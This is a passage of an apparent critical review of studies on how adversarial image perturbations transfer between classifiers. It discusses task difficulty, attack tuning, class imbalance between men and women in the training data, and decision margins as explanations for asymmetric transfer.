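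The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of task difficulty. The tasks used different photographs, and attack strength may have differed between tasks because the researchers tuned each attack on the source model, within a limit on how much the image could visibly change. The researchers excluded images that the source misclassified, but they seem to have counted images that only the target already misclassified, which would add more false transfers on the harder task. These errors are too few to explain the highest transfer rates, at which nearly every example transferred.

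Every transfer was between models trained on the same task, so no attack on a bicycle classifier, for instance, was tried on a classifier of men and women. If a harder task makes a model a weaker target, examples should transfer better from easy tasks to hard ones than in reverse, but this is an untested prediction from the results.

Alecci and colleagues kept the task the same and varied the ratio of men to women in the training images, which probably affects the margin. The ratio ranged from 1:1 to 1:4. When the target was trained on the most unequal data, attacks on images of men were effective whatever the ratio in the source's training data, but making the target classify a woman as a man was extremely hard. Training on unequal numbers tends to move the boundary towards the rarer class, which would leave images of men with smaller margins.

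This comes closer to isolating the effect of the margin than the comparison of tasks does, although the researchers did not report the margins. It also shows that a single success rate for a target can hide a large difference between its classes. Transfer between two models could therefore appear asymmetric only because the two directions were tested on different proportions of men and women.
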